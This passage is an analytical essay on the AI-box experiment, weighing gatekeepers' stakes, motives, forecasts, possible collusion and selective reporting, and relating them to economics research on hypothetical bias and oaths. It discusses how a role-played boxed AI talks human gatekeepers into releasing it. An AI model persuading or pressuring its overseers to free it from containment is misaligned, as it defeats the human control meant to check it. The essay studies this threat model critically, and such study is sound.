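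The figure of 0.1 is also too low, because Shulman's motives became relevant only after he had released the AI. Suppose that the stakes have no effect, but that observers will move a gatekeeper out of the large-stakes group if he is the only one in it to release the AI and later says he didn't care about the money. A perfect split then appears whenever both small-stakes games end in release and the third release comes from any of the other three games. That happens in three of the ten possible arrangements, which brings the probability back to 0.3. If Shulman had said before the game that he didn't care about the money, 0.1 would have been fair.

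Wallace also said afterwards that he had paid no attention to the money. If Shulman's report is enough to move him into the indifferent group, Wallace's should be too. The indifferent gatekeepers then released the AI in three games out of four, and D. Alex, the only gatekeeper outside that group, refused. The one-sided p for that division is 0.4, so the pattern is weaker than it was before the gatekeepers' motives were considered.

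All these figures assume that the games differed only in the gatekeeper's stakes, but they differed in other ways too. Yudkowsky had $10 or $20 to lose in 2002 and thousands of dollars to win later, so the larger stakes should have made him try harder as well. He describes a desperate effort that failed, and says he stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. In the comments he added that the gatekeepers had probably not understood how far he would go, and so had not really given informed consent. Selection may also have worked in the opposite direction from the one he noticed. One commenter suggested that people willing to bet thousands on their own determination would be unusually determined, and so harder to beat whether or not they could imagine being persuaded.

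A commenter called David predicted that Yudkowsky would lose more often if the losers had to pay thousands of dollars. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky had already tested this, citing the end of the essay. That test consisted of only three games, one of which Yudkowsky won, so it is weak evidence.

### The suspicion of collusion

Some people who heard about the first two games thought Yudkowsky must have staged them. He quotes a Something Awful forum poster who could not see why anyone would take the AI player seriously "when there's $10 to be had". The poster concluded that either the tests were fake or Yudkowsky was an evil genius, but $10 is too small a stake to give that conclusion much support.

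A commenter on the 2008 essay, whom others addressed as Ron Garret, argued more convincingly that an AI player could buy the gatekeeper's announcement. He imagined sending the gatekeeper $500 by PayPal, with another $500 to follow once the gatekeeper announced a release. He thought this much more likely than genuine persuasion, and he objected that keeping experimental data secret is "anathema to science". He said he had enormous respect for Yudkowsky, but that assuming his honesty would be exactly the kind of bias the blog was meant to overcome.

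Wallace answered that his game had involved no unfair tricks, and that he and Yudkowsky had followed both the letter and the spirit of the rules. Garret asked how anyone could know that Wallace was not Yudkowsky under another name. Wallace noted that he hadn't let the AI out. Another commenter searched for five minutes and found traces of Nathan Russell elsewhere online, which is decent evidence that Russell exists but doesn't show whether he was honest.

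Shulman later gave a more substantial reply. He asked why Yudkowsky, if he had won by collusion, would have gone on to play and lose two games for large stakes, which he must have expected to win. This argument rules out all five games being staged, but it is weaker against the possibility that only the wins were, since faked wins followed by honest losses would produce the same record. A man who had faked some wins might still try an honest game when a stranger offered him $5,000, particularly if losing would hurt only his pride, and Yudkowsky does not mention owing anything after a refusal.

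Shulman's own conduct is better evidence against bribery. He argued publicly that the results showed no "persuasive superpower" and did not prove that boxing fails. An accomplice who had agreed to promote the results would be unlikely to play them down. Yudkowsky also disclosed his two defeats in an essay about succeeding against the odds, though he could not have counted on keeping them secret because the rules allowed both gatekeepers to announce them. Bribery would have required three separate gatekeepers to lie, which seems less likely than some mixture of persuasion, curiosity and indifference to $20.

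A milder theory, which involves no bribe, is that a gatekeeper might decide during the game that the public ought to fear AI more than it does, and that a reported release would help. Several commenters on the essay thought of this independently, as did a friend of the pseudonymous writer Arepo (2011), in *AI in a box*, a thread on a forum for utilitarians. Some people thought an AI player who made this argument would obviously break the rule against real-world considerations, while others argued that the player would only be pointing out a consequence that existed anyway. Yudkowsky denied using any "super-clever special trick" and said he had not violated the spirit of the experiment.

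The pattern of results does not rule out this theory. Many people would give up $20 for a cause they had come to believe in, but few would give up $5,000, so the theory, like Shulman's, predicts more releases in the games with lower stakes. Questioning the gatekeeper beforehand would not reveal the motive either, because he would acquire it only during the conversation, and his stated commitment could have been sincere when he made it.

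### How the refusals dropped out of the story

Yudkowsky never added the three later games to his rules page, where he still writes that the test has "actually been run on two occasions", both ending in the AI's release. The foot of the page credits the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a name the Singularity Institute adopted only in 2013, so someone has updated the site since the refusals without correcting the count. He did disclose the losses in 2008, but in an essay about determination that a reader interested in AI containment might never open. The commenter who thought of staking $2,000 had known only about the successes until reaching the essay's last paragraphs.

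The thread that Arepo started in 2011 illustrates how the shorter version circulated. Arepo had read the rules page and described two games, each ending with a confident gatekeeper releasing the AI. Another member, DanielLC, thought Yudkowsky's record was not perfect. Arepo knew of only two games and asked whether there had been others. DanielLC had read on RationalWiki that two gatekeepers had won, one of them Wallace, but had never found complete information. He later quoted Yudkowsky's remark about having no special trick and linked to the 2008 essay. That essay contains the full tally, but neither of them mentioned it.

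The omission matters more for some arguments than for others. In the discussion of collusion, one participant told Shulman that an AI doesn't need to win most of the time, because if it has a 1% chance of talking its way out, no other precaution can make the box more than 99% secure. Shulman replied that other precautions could make the AI less likely to try, just as a prisoner might not attempt an escape with a 1% chance of success if the penalty for failure were death. The participant answered that prisoners in bad enough conditions do attempt such escapes. On either view, a single genuine release is worrying despite two refusals.

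Estimating how often confident gatekeepers give in requires counting the games in which they refused as well as those in which they released the AI. Gatekeepers released the AI in three of Yudkowsky's five games, but the rules page reports only two games, both of which ended in release. The page also doesn't mention the sums that the gatekeepers who refused were playing for.

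## Later games between volunteers: motives, forecasts and logs

From 2013 on, other players published what Yudkowsky had mostly left out: why the gatekeeper wanted to play, how likely he thought he was to give in, and occasionally the conversation itself. Tuxedage, the AI player who chose opponents by the size of their bids, left the fullest record. He questioned three of his gatekeepers before they played and repeated some of the questions afterwards.

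### Tuxedage's gatekeepers

Tuxedage lost his first game as the AI player in January 2013, to a gatekeeper called Leotal. About seven months later he played SoundLogic, a stranger who had won all his earlier games as a gatekeeper. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage insists that SoundLogic was trying to win. But SoundLogic said he played out of curiosity. He couldn't imagine what kind of argument might move him, thought this a glaring hole in his knowledge, and wanted to see how he would respond. He released the AI after about two hours.

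When readers asked whether he stood by the decision, he first said he wasn't sure and then, after "a fair bit of thought", that he didn't. He suggested that the game had induced a phase of wanting to let the AI out, which had lasted too long to call a momentary lapse. A passing phase would be enough for a real AI, since nobody could reverse the release. But Yudkowsky's early correspondents meant something different when they talked about being convinced.

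The report of this game annoyed a reader called Alexei. "It's not that hard to say no!" he wrote, and he challenged any AI player who had played at least one game. One commenter warned him that not understanding how people give in might be a very good predictor of giving in. Tuxedage usually refused to play people he knew, but he made an exception for Alexei. Alexei told him that he himself was either underestimating how convincing people can be or overestimating other people's defences, and that he wanted to know which. He put Tuxedage's chance of winning at 2%. Another gatekeeper, who was anonymous, put it at under 1%. This gatekeeper wanted to confirm that he would win easily and to find out why anyone had ever lost.

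Both gatekeepers refused to release the AI. In the statements Tuxedage published in *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, Alexei wrote that he had come close to losing a couple of times. The anonymous gatekeeper said that he saw what Tuxedage was doing only just in time, and that he might well have given in if Tuxedage's earlier posts had revealed less about his methods.

In a later note, Tuxedage announced a win over another anonymous gatekeeper and gave his record as three wins and three losses. He lost to Leotal, Alexei and the first anonymous gatekeeper. Two of his wins were against SoundLogic, who released him, and the gatekeeper in the note. The third may be another release, or a game he won as the gatekeeper when his opponent conceded and agreed to stay in the box.

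None of the three gatekeepers Tuxedage questioned held the belief that Yudkowsky's policy had required. He asked each of them how likely a real "oracle" AI, one confined to answering questions, was to beat them. SoundLogic said 30%, the anonymous gatekeeper 50% and Alexei 99%. They were confident only of beating a human opponent in a game. Tuxedage acknowledged that because his gatekeepers already believed they could lose to a real AI, he wasn't sure he had changed anything.

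### How good were the forecasts?

SoundLogic first gave Tuxedage a 1% chance and raised it to 10% after hearing stories about his previous games. Tuxedage's own forecasts were 95% against SoundLogic, 90% against Alexei and 85% against the anonymous gatekeeper.

SoundLogic's decision to release the AI makes the gatekeepers look overconfident, but three games are too few to establish much. If the gatekeepers' true chances of releasing the AI were 10%, 2% and 1%, at least one would release it about 13% of the time. Replacing the 10% with SoundLogic's original 1% lowers that figure to 4%. Tuxedage's forecasts as the AI player implied an average of 2.7 releases, and he got one. If his forecasts had been right, he would have got one release or none less than 3% of the time. The results therefore suggest at least as strongly that he was overconfident as that the gatekeepers were.

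Two correct predictions of refusal don't show that the gatekeepers knew themselves well, either. Suppose Alexei and the anonymous gatekeeper were right about how close they came to giving in, and each had a 40% chance of doing so. There would still have been a 36% chance that both refused, and their forecasts of 2% and under 1% would then have looked accurate.

Alexei and Tuxedage also made their forecasts before they agreed to change the rules in Alexei's favour.

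### What a release would have cost

Tuxedage describes the stakes in these two games as $300 to play and $750 if he won. The $750 includes the $300, since his previous post lists a price of $300 regardless of outcome plus an "additional" $450 for a win. In the comments, he mentions people willing to pay him "$300-$750". Only $450 therefore depended on whether the gatekeeper released the AI. SoundLogic had paid $20 to play and owed another $40 on release.

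Alexei put his chance of giving in at 2%, so he could expect to pay $309, which was the $300 fee plus $9 for the 2% chance of losing $450. Someone who put that chance at 40% could expect to pay $480. The higher expected cost deterred self-doubters a little, but most of it was a flat fee that didn't depend on whether the player gave in, so paying it didn't show resolve.

Even the $450 may have been a smaller stake than it looks. Tuxedage sent the winnings to MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and one reader pointed out that anyone who already gave MIRI a lot of money could play for free by counting the payment as a donation. Tuxedage answered that Alexei had raised the same concern, because he donated to MIRI anyway. If Alexei would simply have given $450 less later in the year, a release would have cost him nothing. If he would have kept his other donations the same but valued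 each dollar MIRI received at 60 cents, it would have cost him the equivalent of $180.

Another reader noticed that the AI player seemed to have no chance, in Tuxedage's games or in Yudkowsky's, when a serious amount of money was at stake. Shulman's decision to release the AI contradicts this. Among the three gatekeepers Tuxedage questioned, the one with $40 at stake released the AI and the two with $450 at stake refused. If exactly one of the three was bound to give in and the money had no effect on which one, there was a one in three chance that it would be the gatekeeper with $40 at stake.

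Alexei's account suggests that the money affected him before the game began. He wrote that once he had staked it, he "started thinking a lot more seriously" about how the AI might win and how he should defend. He had a week and a half to study the rules. He worried that the AI player could write a backstory in which release was obviously safe and asked for protection against this, so they agreed that the gatekeeper would decide the facts of the fictional world. If the AI argued that people were dying every day it stayed confined, Alexei could reply that in this world nobody dies.

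This was a large concession because it gave the gatekeeper control over much of A, the earlier model's term for the strength of the case for release within the story. Tuxedage had expected it to reduce his chances only slightly and declined to use it as an excuse, but Alexei came to believe that he himself would have lost under the original rules. Alexei also had to leave as soon as the agreed two and a half hours ended, and Tuxedage thought he would have won with more time. If Alexei was right about the rules, the stake helped him mainly by making him prepare, which led to rules that made his task easier.

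The anonymous gatekeeper behaved less like someone protecting $450. He had prepared by studying Tuxedage's posts, and he set out to mislead him. But he talked for five hours, about twice as long as he had to, so he evidently wanted something from the conversation besides the result.

### What outsiders can check

Tuxedage said that he would not reveal his logs for any price, but he let Leotal read the SoundLogic log and Alexei read the anonymous gatekeeper's. Each confirmed that the players had followed the rules, which makes it much less likely that the games were invented. But both readers had earlier played against Tuxedage, and neither said how hard the gatekeeper had tried. A commenter called D_Alex, apparently the man who had refused Yudkowsky, suspected that players hid their logs because the winning arguments looked weak in retrospect.

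One log of a release is public. pinkgothic (2015), in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, published the game's conversation and the talk before and after it. The gatekeeper, Tarwedge, was pinkgothic's regular partner in text role-play. No money was at stake. Tarwedge wanted to play because he didn't think the AI could win against a gatekeeper who did the job properly, and to test his own conviction. He gave pinkgothic a 0% chance because he intended to keep the AI in by any means. His forecast expressed his resolve as a probability, without allowing for the chance that his resolve might fail.

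Tarwedge clearly made an effort. For most of the game he set the pace, asked the questions and evaded the AI's, and afterwards he said that he had been trying to run down the clock. But he was working within the fiction, and pinkgothic thought he was so invested in the role that he found it hard to step outside it. The rules did not require him to have arguments for keeping the AI confined, but by pinkgothic's account he eventually felt that he had run out of them.

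Before the game, pinkgothic had stated that the AI would lose if it was still confined at 19:18. The published times show that Tarwedge released it about two minutes after that deadline, two hours and 32 minutes into the game. When he realised, he swore and said that he hadn't thought to check the clock. The release still counts because they were using Tuxedage's rules, which also let a game run past the agreed minimum. But Tarwedge's whole plan had been to hold out until time ran out, and a report of the outcome alone would not have shown that he forgot to watch the time.

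The two players reconstructed part of the log from memory, because only Tarwedge was recording and his computer restarted during the game. An acquaintance of pinkgothic's who reviewed the game judged it a legitimate win. Her one concern was that the agreed backstory, in which Tarwedge's character headed the project and employed competent engineers, implied that the AI was probably well made. She doubted that the backstory had decided the outcome.

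Readers still disagreed after publication, but they now had a log to argue from. One wrote that he would never do what Tarwedge had done if he were worried about the AI, yet he found the log convincing evidence that somebody would. Another still didn't believe the result, but accepted that this game, unlike the secret ones, seemed to be real, and admitted to being confused.

Readers can also use logs to check a gatekeeper's claim that he nearly lost. In another game, the gatekeeper refused to release the AI, said he had nearly lost, and published the conversation. One reader replied that considering release is very different from almost granting it. Logs of Alexei's games might likewise show that he was not as close to losing as he said, or they might show that he was closer.

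*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (Datawitch, 2024) describes a game but includes no log. Datawitch's housemate, Ra, proposed it. Datawitch at first dismissed the idea, believing it was impossible to lose, but agreed after realizing that Ra seriously expected to win. They dropped the usual $20 stake because it was an "irrelevant amount of money" to Datawitch, a well-paid software engineer, and Ra could not afford a sum that would matter to Datawitch. A commenter observed that Datawitch could have agreed to pay Ra after a release, which would have allowed a stake of any size. They told a few friends beforehand but made no public announcement. Datawitch released the AI after about four hours.

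Datawitch kept the log private because it contained things they would not want posted, and thought the conversation would have been different if they had expected an audience. Planning to publish logs could therefore make both players more guarded. As a compromise, one commenter suggested that a trusted reader report only whether there was a bribe and whether the gatekeeper's motive for giving in was to spread the word about AI safety.

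A gatekeeper's refusal to release the AI may need as much explaining as a release. Double's *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection* reports the game that followed the LessWrong post looking for an opponent. Double played the AI and DaemonicSigil the gatekeeper, with no money at stake and a witness present. Double had prepared only one approach, which failed at the gatekeeper's first reply, and gave up after carrying on for a while without a plan. DaemonicSigil kept the AI in, but the game didn't show how he would have coped with a better opponent.

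| Gatekeeper | Motive or attitude beforehand | Chance given to the AI player | Extra cost of release | Outcome | What outsiders have |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoundLogic | Curious how he would respond | 1%, then 10% | $40 | Release | One earlier gatekeeper read the log |
| Alexei | Wanted to know why others gave in | 2% | $450 | Refusal | The players' statements |
| Anonymous | Wanted to confirm that winning was trivial | Under 1% | $450 | Refusal | One earlier gatekeeper read the log |
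| Tarwedge | Wanted to test his own conviction | 0% | None | Release | Public log, partly reconstructed |
| Datawitch | Thought losing impossible | No figure given | None | Release | The gatekeeper's account |
| DaemonicSigil | Expected an interesting game | No figure given | None | Refusal | Excerpts and a witness |

### "It's not that hard to say no"

Many readers of these reports agree with Alexei's original message. V_V, a commenter on Tuxedage's post, argued that the gatekeeper never has to concede, so any gatekeeper who lost or struggled to win was playing badly. Another commenter, Sly, had played twice and found winning trivial.

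One commenter replied that a gatekeeper who refuses to think about the conversation misunderstands the game, because he is supposed to do what a real guard would do in his position. The commenter compared this refusal to winning at chess by grabbing the opponent's king. When others quoted the rules to him, he withdrew his account of them.

V_V is therefore right that a gatekeeper who keeps saying no can't lose, but that doesn't predict who will keep saying it. One commenter thought that gatekeepers lose when they start to feel that something matters more than winning the game. On this view, they stop wanting to refuse even though they still know how.

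Datawitch's game is the best evidence for this view. Datawitch planned to break character if necessary, and even to admit that the AI was right and then refuse anyway. That strategy is supposed to be unbeatable, but Datawitch still gave in. When asked whether Ra's approach would work a second time, Datawitch said that it would, and faster. But no money was involved and Ra was a close friend, so a sceptic can reply that Datawitch had little reason to stay stubborn for four hours.

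Alexei and the anonymous gatekeeper are harder cases to interpret, because both refused to release the AI and won, but changed their explanations. Alexei concluded that being unable to think of a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate one's chance of being persuaded. The anonymous gatekeeper had expected to win easily by taking nothing seriously. He said this worked for a long time, until Tuxedage found a way to make him care about the discussion. Although he won, he said the game had "completely and utterly refuted" his reason for playing.

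It is hard to know how far to believe them, because they were describing their own states of mind after a long and exhausting conversation, and each had paid $300 for it. Both volunteered that it had been worth the money, as SoundLogic had said about his $40. People who have paid $300 are more comfortable believing that they narrowly resisted an expert than that they spent an evening refusing a stranger. Tuxedage also wondered whether he had merely been lucky once and then impressed his gatekeepers through "post-purchase rationalization".

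The expense can't explain all of it, because gatekeepers who paid nothing also changed their minds. Before his game, Tarwedge gave a real oracle AI a 25% chance of persuading him, and afterwards he gave it 90%. But he and Datawitch had released the AI, and they had a different reason to be impressed, because losing to a formidable opponent is less embarrassing than losing to an ordinary one. The forecasts are better evidence than the explanations, because the gatekeepers made them before they knew the result. Four gatekeepers gave their opponent a chance of 10% or less, and two of them released the AI.

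Some sceptics have offered to bet on their view. In the comments on Datawitch's post, one reader offered to play as the gatekeeper at odds of ten to one, staking at least $10,000 against $1,000. Someone who makes this bet purely for profit must think his chance of giving in is below one in eleven, or about 9%, so the offer is better evidence of his confidence than a statement alone. He suspected that gatekeepers give in because they don't take the test seriously enough, and risking $10,000 would be a good way to test that. But he also predicted that nobody would accept, which weakens the evidence because he would lose nothing if he was right.

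### Who got to play, and which games got reported

More people want to be gatekeepers than AI players, so AI players can usually choose their opponents. Yudkowsky at first chose his based on what they believed. Double took the first volunteer and later regretted not picking someone more likely to lose. After SoundLogic let the AI out, Tuxedage received many challenges as a result. He took the highest bids and found two people willing to pay his price.

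In the comments on his post, one reader who was nearly certain he would lose wanted to play for the learning value, but would pay only about €100. V_V, who was certain he would win, offered to play for nothing if they agreed to publish the log if he won. Tuxedage turned him down because others were ready to pay hundreds of dollars without asking for the log. Selling the places to the highest bidders thus excluded both someone who expected to lose and a confident sceptic with a public position to defend, who was much closer to the person Yudkowsky had wanted to test. The two who played were rich and curious enough to spend $300 on the experience, and nobody knows whether such people resist better or worse than others.

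Tuxedage then raised his price to $3,000 for a game and another $3,000 for a win, hoping that nobody would accept.

Volunteers from outside this circle are rare. One commenter remembered a series of early games in which most of the gatekeepers probably had no connection with LessWrong. Every gatekeeper released the AI except a fundamentalist Christian woman, who thought artificial intelligence immoral and would not discuss the matter past a certain point. The commenter called his own memory "extremely fallible", so the story is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a commitment may rest on something other than an estimate of risk.

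Selective reporting distorts the record further. The posts by Tuxedage, pinkgothic, Datawitch and Double report at least four releases in nine games (44%). But commenters mention other refusals in passing. Sly mentioned two. One of Datawitch's readers had refused "with ease" in a game with a friend around 2015, and another had won as a gatekeeper without reporting it and wondered how many others had done the same. Adding these four games lowers the rate to 31%, and SoundLogic's earlier wins, an unstated number of games, would lower it further.

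Uneven reporting could account for most of the apparent success of AI players. As an invented example, suppose gatekeepers release the AI in 10% of games, and players write up 90% of releases but only 20% of refusals. Out of 100 games, readers would hear about 9 releases and 18 refusals, and might conclude that a third of gatekeepers give in.

The published logs are selected in the opposite direction. A gatekeeper who refused has no embarrassment to hide and no secret method to protect, and he may want to boast. An AI player who won may want to use the same approach again, and a gatekeeper who gave in may regret things he said. Players therefore tend to report releases but publish the logs of refusals. Pinkgothic's game is a rare exception, though its players had at first assured each other that they would keep the log private.

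## Experiments on stated and actual choices when money is at stake

Only a few gatekeepers in the volunteer games forecast their own behaviour, and none of the reports compares the same test with and without something to lose. Economists have made that comparison hundreds of times with purchases and donations. In a typical experiment, one group says what it would pay for something but pays nothing, while a second group answers the same question and actually pays. The gap between the two amounts is called hypothetical bias, and researchers usually express it as a ratio. If the first group offers $27 on average and the second pays $20, the ratio is 1.35.

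### The size of the gap

In early experiments, people asked what they would pay for a hunting permit named higher amounts than others actually paid, but stated and actual demand for pints of strawberries agreed. List and Gallet (2001) pooled 29 studies in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* and found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about three on average.

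Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, objected that a few odd results had too much influence on List and Gallet's conclusions. One experiment, for example, had enormous ratios of stated to actual value but had used different methods to obtain the two. They kept only studies that used the same method for both, which left 28 studies with 83 comparisons. The mean ratio was still 2.60, but the median was only 1.35. A few extreme results can produce such a gap. If nine experiments have a ratio of 1.3 and a tenth has a ratio of 15, the median is 1.3 and the mean is 2.67.

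Later reviews found much the same pattern. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) covers 87 studies and reports a median close to that of Murphy and colleagues. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, a review of 50 papers, reports only an average, which is high.

| Review | Studies or papers | Comparisons | Mean ratio | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
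| List and Gallet | 29 | 58 | About 3 | Not given |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 | 83 | 2.60 | 1.35 |
| *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* | 50 | 159 | 3.2 | Not given |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 | 462 | 2.11 | 1.41 |

The ratios that Murphy and colleagues collected range from 0.76, where people paid more than others had said they would, to 25.08. In the larger collection, nine-tenths of the ratios are below about 4.

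Murphy and colleagues also found that the bias grows with the sum people name. Their model predicts a ratio of stated to actual value of about 1 when the stated value is $10, 1.5 when it is $21.50 and 2 when it is $32.50. This may be partly an artefact, since exaggerated answers are more likely to be large.

None of these ratios can correct a gatekeeper's forecast, because he doesn't name a sum of money. Dividing Alexei's 2% by 1.35 would be meaningless. The results are more useful for showing that what people say about themselves is usually about right or moderately exaggerated, but occasionally wildly wrong. A shop can set its prices on that basis, but anyone who relies on guards has to worry about the extreme cases, because containment fails if even one guard releases the AI.

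The direction of the bias is harder to apply to AI-box tests. Shoppers may overstate what they would pay because a generous answer sounds good and costs them nothing. Before an AI-box test, the equivalent answer is "I would refuse". During a test with no money at stake, the easy choice may be to release the AI, because that pleases the AI player and makes for a better story. The lack of consequences could therefore increase both the commitments to refuse and the releases.

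*From Hypothetical to Real* (2025), a study of pawn-shop deals, is closer to a gatekeeper's situation because its participants had to hold out against another person. It compares the prices sellers said they wanted with the prices they accepted after bargaining. Sellers settled for less than they had asked, and the gap was wider for personal possessions than for things they had bought or found. But some of the gap is tactical, since a seller who would be content with $300 has a good reason to ask for $500. A gatekeeper might likewise exaggerate his resolve to discourage the AI player.

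### Where payment changes behaviour

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The effects of financial incentives in experiments*, reviewed 74 experiments that paid participants nothing, a little or a lot depending on their performance. The most common result was that money made no difference to average performance, though higher pay usually reduced the variation in results. Money often improved performance on tasks where extra effort helps, such as many judgement tasks. It also made people less generous and less willing to take risks.

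Payment matters more often when experiments compare some money with none. In *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, Jack Fitzgerald (2026) counted 36 experiments in Camerer and Hogarth's review that made this comparison. In 26 of them, hypothetical stakes shifted the typical result on at least one measure. More recent studies found no significant difference between real and hypothetical stakes in scores on a test of careful reasoning, or in how much less people value a reward when they have to wait for it.

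Payments may fail to change behaviour because they are too small. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, asked 1,195 people online to divide £1 with a stranger. Some divided real money, some had a one-in-ten chance that the money would be real, and some divided imaginary money. Average giving did not differ significantly between the groups. When the researchers repeated the experiment with £5 and 308 people, those with real money kept more, while a one-in-ten chance of real money still had about the same effect as imaginary money. The imaginary choices also varied less than the real ones, contrary to the usual pattern, because people clustered around an equal split.

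Brañas-Garza and colleagues then checked whether people understood the instructions. Only about 30% of those who read that the payment was hypothetical realised that they would receive nothing. What people gave depended more on what they believed about the payment than on what the instructions said. Some of the "hypothetical" groups in this literature may therefore have expected money, in which case the published gaps are too small.

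*Real Incentives Really Matter* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants tried slightly harder for hypothetical pay than when nobody mentioned pay, but much less hard than for real pay. Greatly increasing the hypothetical sums didn't close the gap. Raising the fictional stakes of an AI-box test from one city to all of humanity may similarly add little to a gatekeeper's effort.

These results make it doubtful that the $10 and $20 in Yudkowsky's first games had much effect. They also fit Alexei's statement that his $450 made him think harder and prepare, since money tends to increase that kind of effort. If real money makes people less generous, it should also discourage a gatekeeper from releasing the AI as a favour to the other player. But resisting an argument may not depend much on effort. A gatekeeper who concentrates harder might notice a flaw in the AI's case, or might follow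 it more closely and be convinced.

### Whether stakes weaken persuasion

Most of this research measures how stakes change an average choice. Fitzgerald argues that this is the wrong measure for an experiment on the effect of some intervention, because stakes matter there only if they change the size of the effect. In an AI-box test, the intervention is the AI player's attempt at persuasion. The chance of release can then be written as

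chance of release = a + bD + cS + d(D × S)

D is 1 if the AI player argues for release and 0 if the AI player and gatekeeper only chat. S is 1 if the stakes are hypothetical and 0 if they are real. Persuasion raises the chance of release by b when the stakes are real and by b + d when they are hypothetical, so d is the bias that matters for studying persuasion.

In an invented example, 40% of gatekeepers release the AI when nothing is at stake and 22% do so when they have $500 to lose. Two different explanations fit these figures.

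| | Mere chat, no stakes | Persuasion, no stakes | Mere chat, $500 | Persuasion, $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money removes releases out of curiosity | 20% | 40% | 2% | 22% |
| Money protects against persuasion | 20% | 40% | 20% | 22% |

In the first row, persuasion adds 20 percentage points whether or not money is at stake, so d is zero. In the second, it adds 20 points without money and only 2 with it, so d is 18. The two explanations differ only in the columns for mere chat, and none of the games in the previous two sections included a comparison with mere chat. So even a large and reliable fall in releases at higher stakes would not have shown that money helps people resist arguments.

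In an earlier version of the paper, Fitzgerald (2024) re-analysed three experiments that varied both the stakes and a second factor. In the first, 348 people divided five euros with a stranger. The money started in either their own envelope or the stranger's. People gave away about 9 percentage points more when the money was imaginary. The effect of the envelope also changed by nearly 10 points, in the opposite direction, though the estimate is imprecise. In the second, hypothetical stakes made people 18 points more likely to buy a yogurt, but did not clearly change the effect of shopping in virtual reality.

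The third, which is the most relevant to persuasion, tested anchoring, the tendency for an arbitrary number to pull people's estimates towards it. Hypothetical stakes shifted the average estimate by 6 points on a 100-point scale but hardly changed the anchor's effect. Camerer and Hogarth had also found no replicated study in which higher incentives alone made violations of rationality disappear. Money may therefore offer little protection if an AI player wins by exploiting a mistake in the gatekeeper's reasoning. It should help more against motives, such as curiosity, that people can set aside when acting on them costs money. However, an anchor is a much cruder influence than two hours of conversation, and nobody in these experiments had resolved beforehand to ignore it.

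### Very large sums

The best evidence that large stakes can override a firm attitude comes from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Many people still reject offers they think unfair, and earlier experiments had found that substantially larger sums made little difference.

In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues used much larger sums than earlier experiments had, and a design that produced many low offers. They found that as the total grew, people became less likely to reject an offer of the same percentage, and rejection rates approached zero. Someone who rejects a 10% offer gives up $2 when the total is $20 and $2,000 when it is $20,000.

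This fits Shulman's view that a serious outside motive would defeat Yudkowsky. But the gatekeeper in an AI-box test does better financially by refusing, whereas the responder in an ultimatum game does better by giving in. A gatekeeper whom a real AI could make rich would be in the responder's position, because refusing would cost him a fortune. Yudkowsky banned real-world inducements, so his games never tested gatekeepers' resolve when refusing was expensive.

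The comparison may be too pessimistic, because someone who accepts an unfair offer gives up only a principle. A guard who believed that release would kill everyone, himself included, would gain little from the money. But a guard who was only following instructions might behave much more like players in the ultimatum game.

### Warnings, oaths and consequences

Researchers have tried to make hypothetical answers more accurate, and an organiser could try the same methods on a gatekeeper's stated commitment. The methods seem to help on average. Atozou and colleagues found a mean ratio of 1.42 (median 1.08) in comparisons that used such a method and 2.52 (median 1.58) in those that did not. But researchers who use these methods may also run better studies in other ways, so the methods may not account for the whole difference.

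The most popular remedy is to tell people, before asking the question, that respondents tend to exaggerate in hypothetical surveys, and to ask them to answer as if the choice were real. Economists call this warning a "cheap talk" script. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, reviewed 131 studies and found that such warnings significantly reduce the bias.

*Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, by Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, is less encouraging. It examined 172 articles that used a warning and published its text. Only twelve of these had tested whether the warning worked. Three found that it did, and four had mixed results. Even the positive results are open to doubt. In an experiment on chicken and beef, for example, people who read the warning stated lower values than people who did not, but nobody in either group paid, so the lower values were not necessarily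 more accurate. An experiment on apples did include a group that paid, but the warning significantly lowered stated values for only one feature of the apples and did not remove the bias.

Warnings seem to work best on people who know little about the product, so they may work less well on gatekeepers in AI-box tests, many of whom have argued about the subject for years. Even a specific example may not help, since McFadzean stayed confident after hearing about Russell's game.

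Another method is to ask people how certain they are and discount the doubtful answers. Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, found strong evidence that this can remove the bias entirely, or even overcorrect it. But it only works if some people admit to doubt. Tarwedge said the AI player had no chance and then released the AI, so this method would not have caught his mistake.

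In *Preference Elicitation under Oath*, Jacquemet, Joule and colleagues (2009) had people swear to tell the truth before bidding in an auction. In one version, the researchers assigned each bidder a value for the item so that they could check whether the bids were honest. Bidders who had sworn the oath and were playing for imaginary money did better than every other group, including those playing for real money. In another version, people bid for dolphin protection, which they valued for themselves, and those under oath made fewer very high bids and fewer bids of zero. In further tests, Jacquemet and colleagues traced the effect to a greater willingness to tell the truth. *Referenda under Oath* (Jacquemet, James and colleagues, 2016) found that people who signed an oath were significantly less likely to vote for a public good in a hypothetical referendum.

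Research on honesty has a poor record of replication, so a very large test of oaths is particularly useful. One well-known finding was that people report more honestly if they sign a declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom. It failed to replicate in 2020, and the journal retracted the original paper the following year. A team led by Janis Zickfeld then tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,500 people in the United States and Britain, who could cheat on their taxes in a game with real money. Their paper, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, reports that ten of the oaths significantly increased honest payment, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The best nearly halved tax evasion. Neither experts nor laypeople correctly predicted which oaths would work best.

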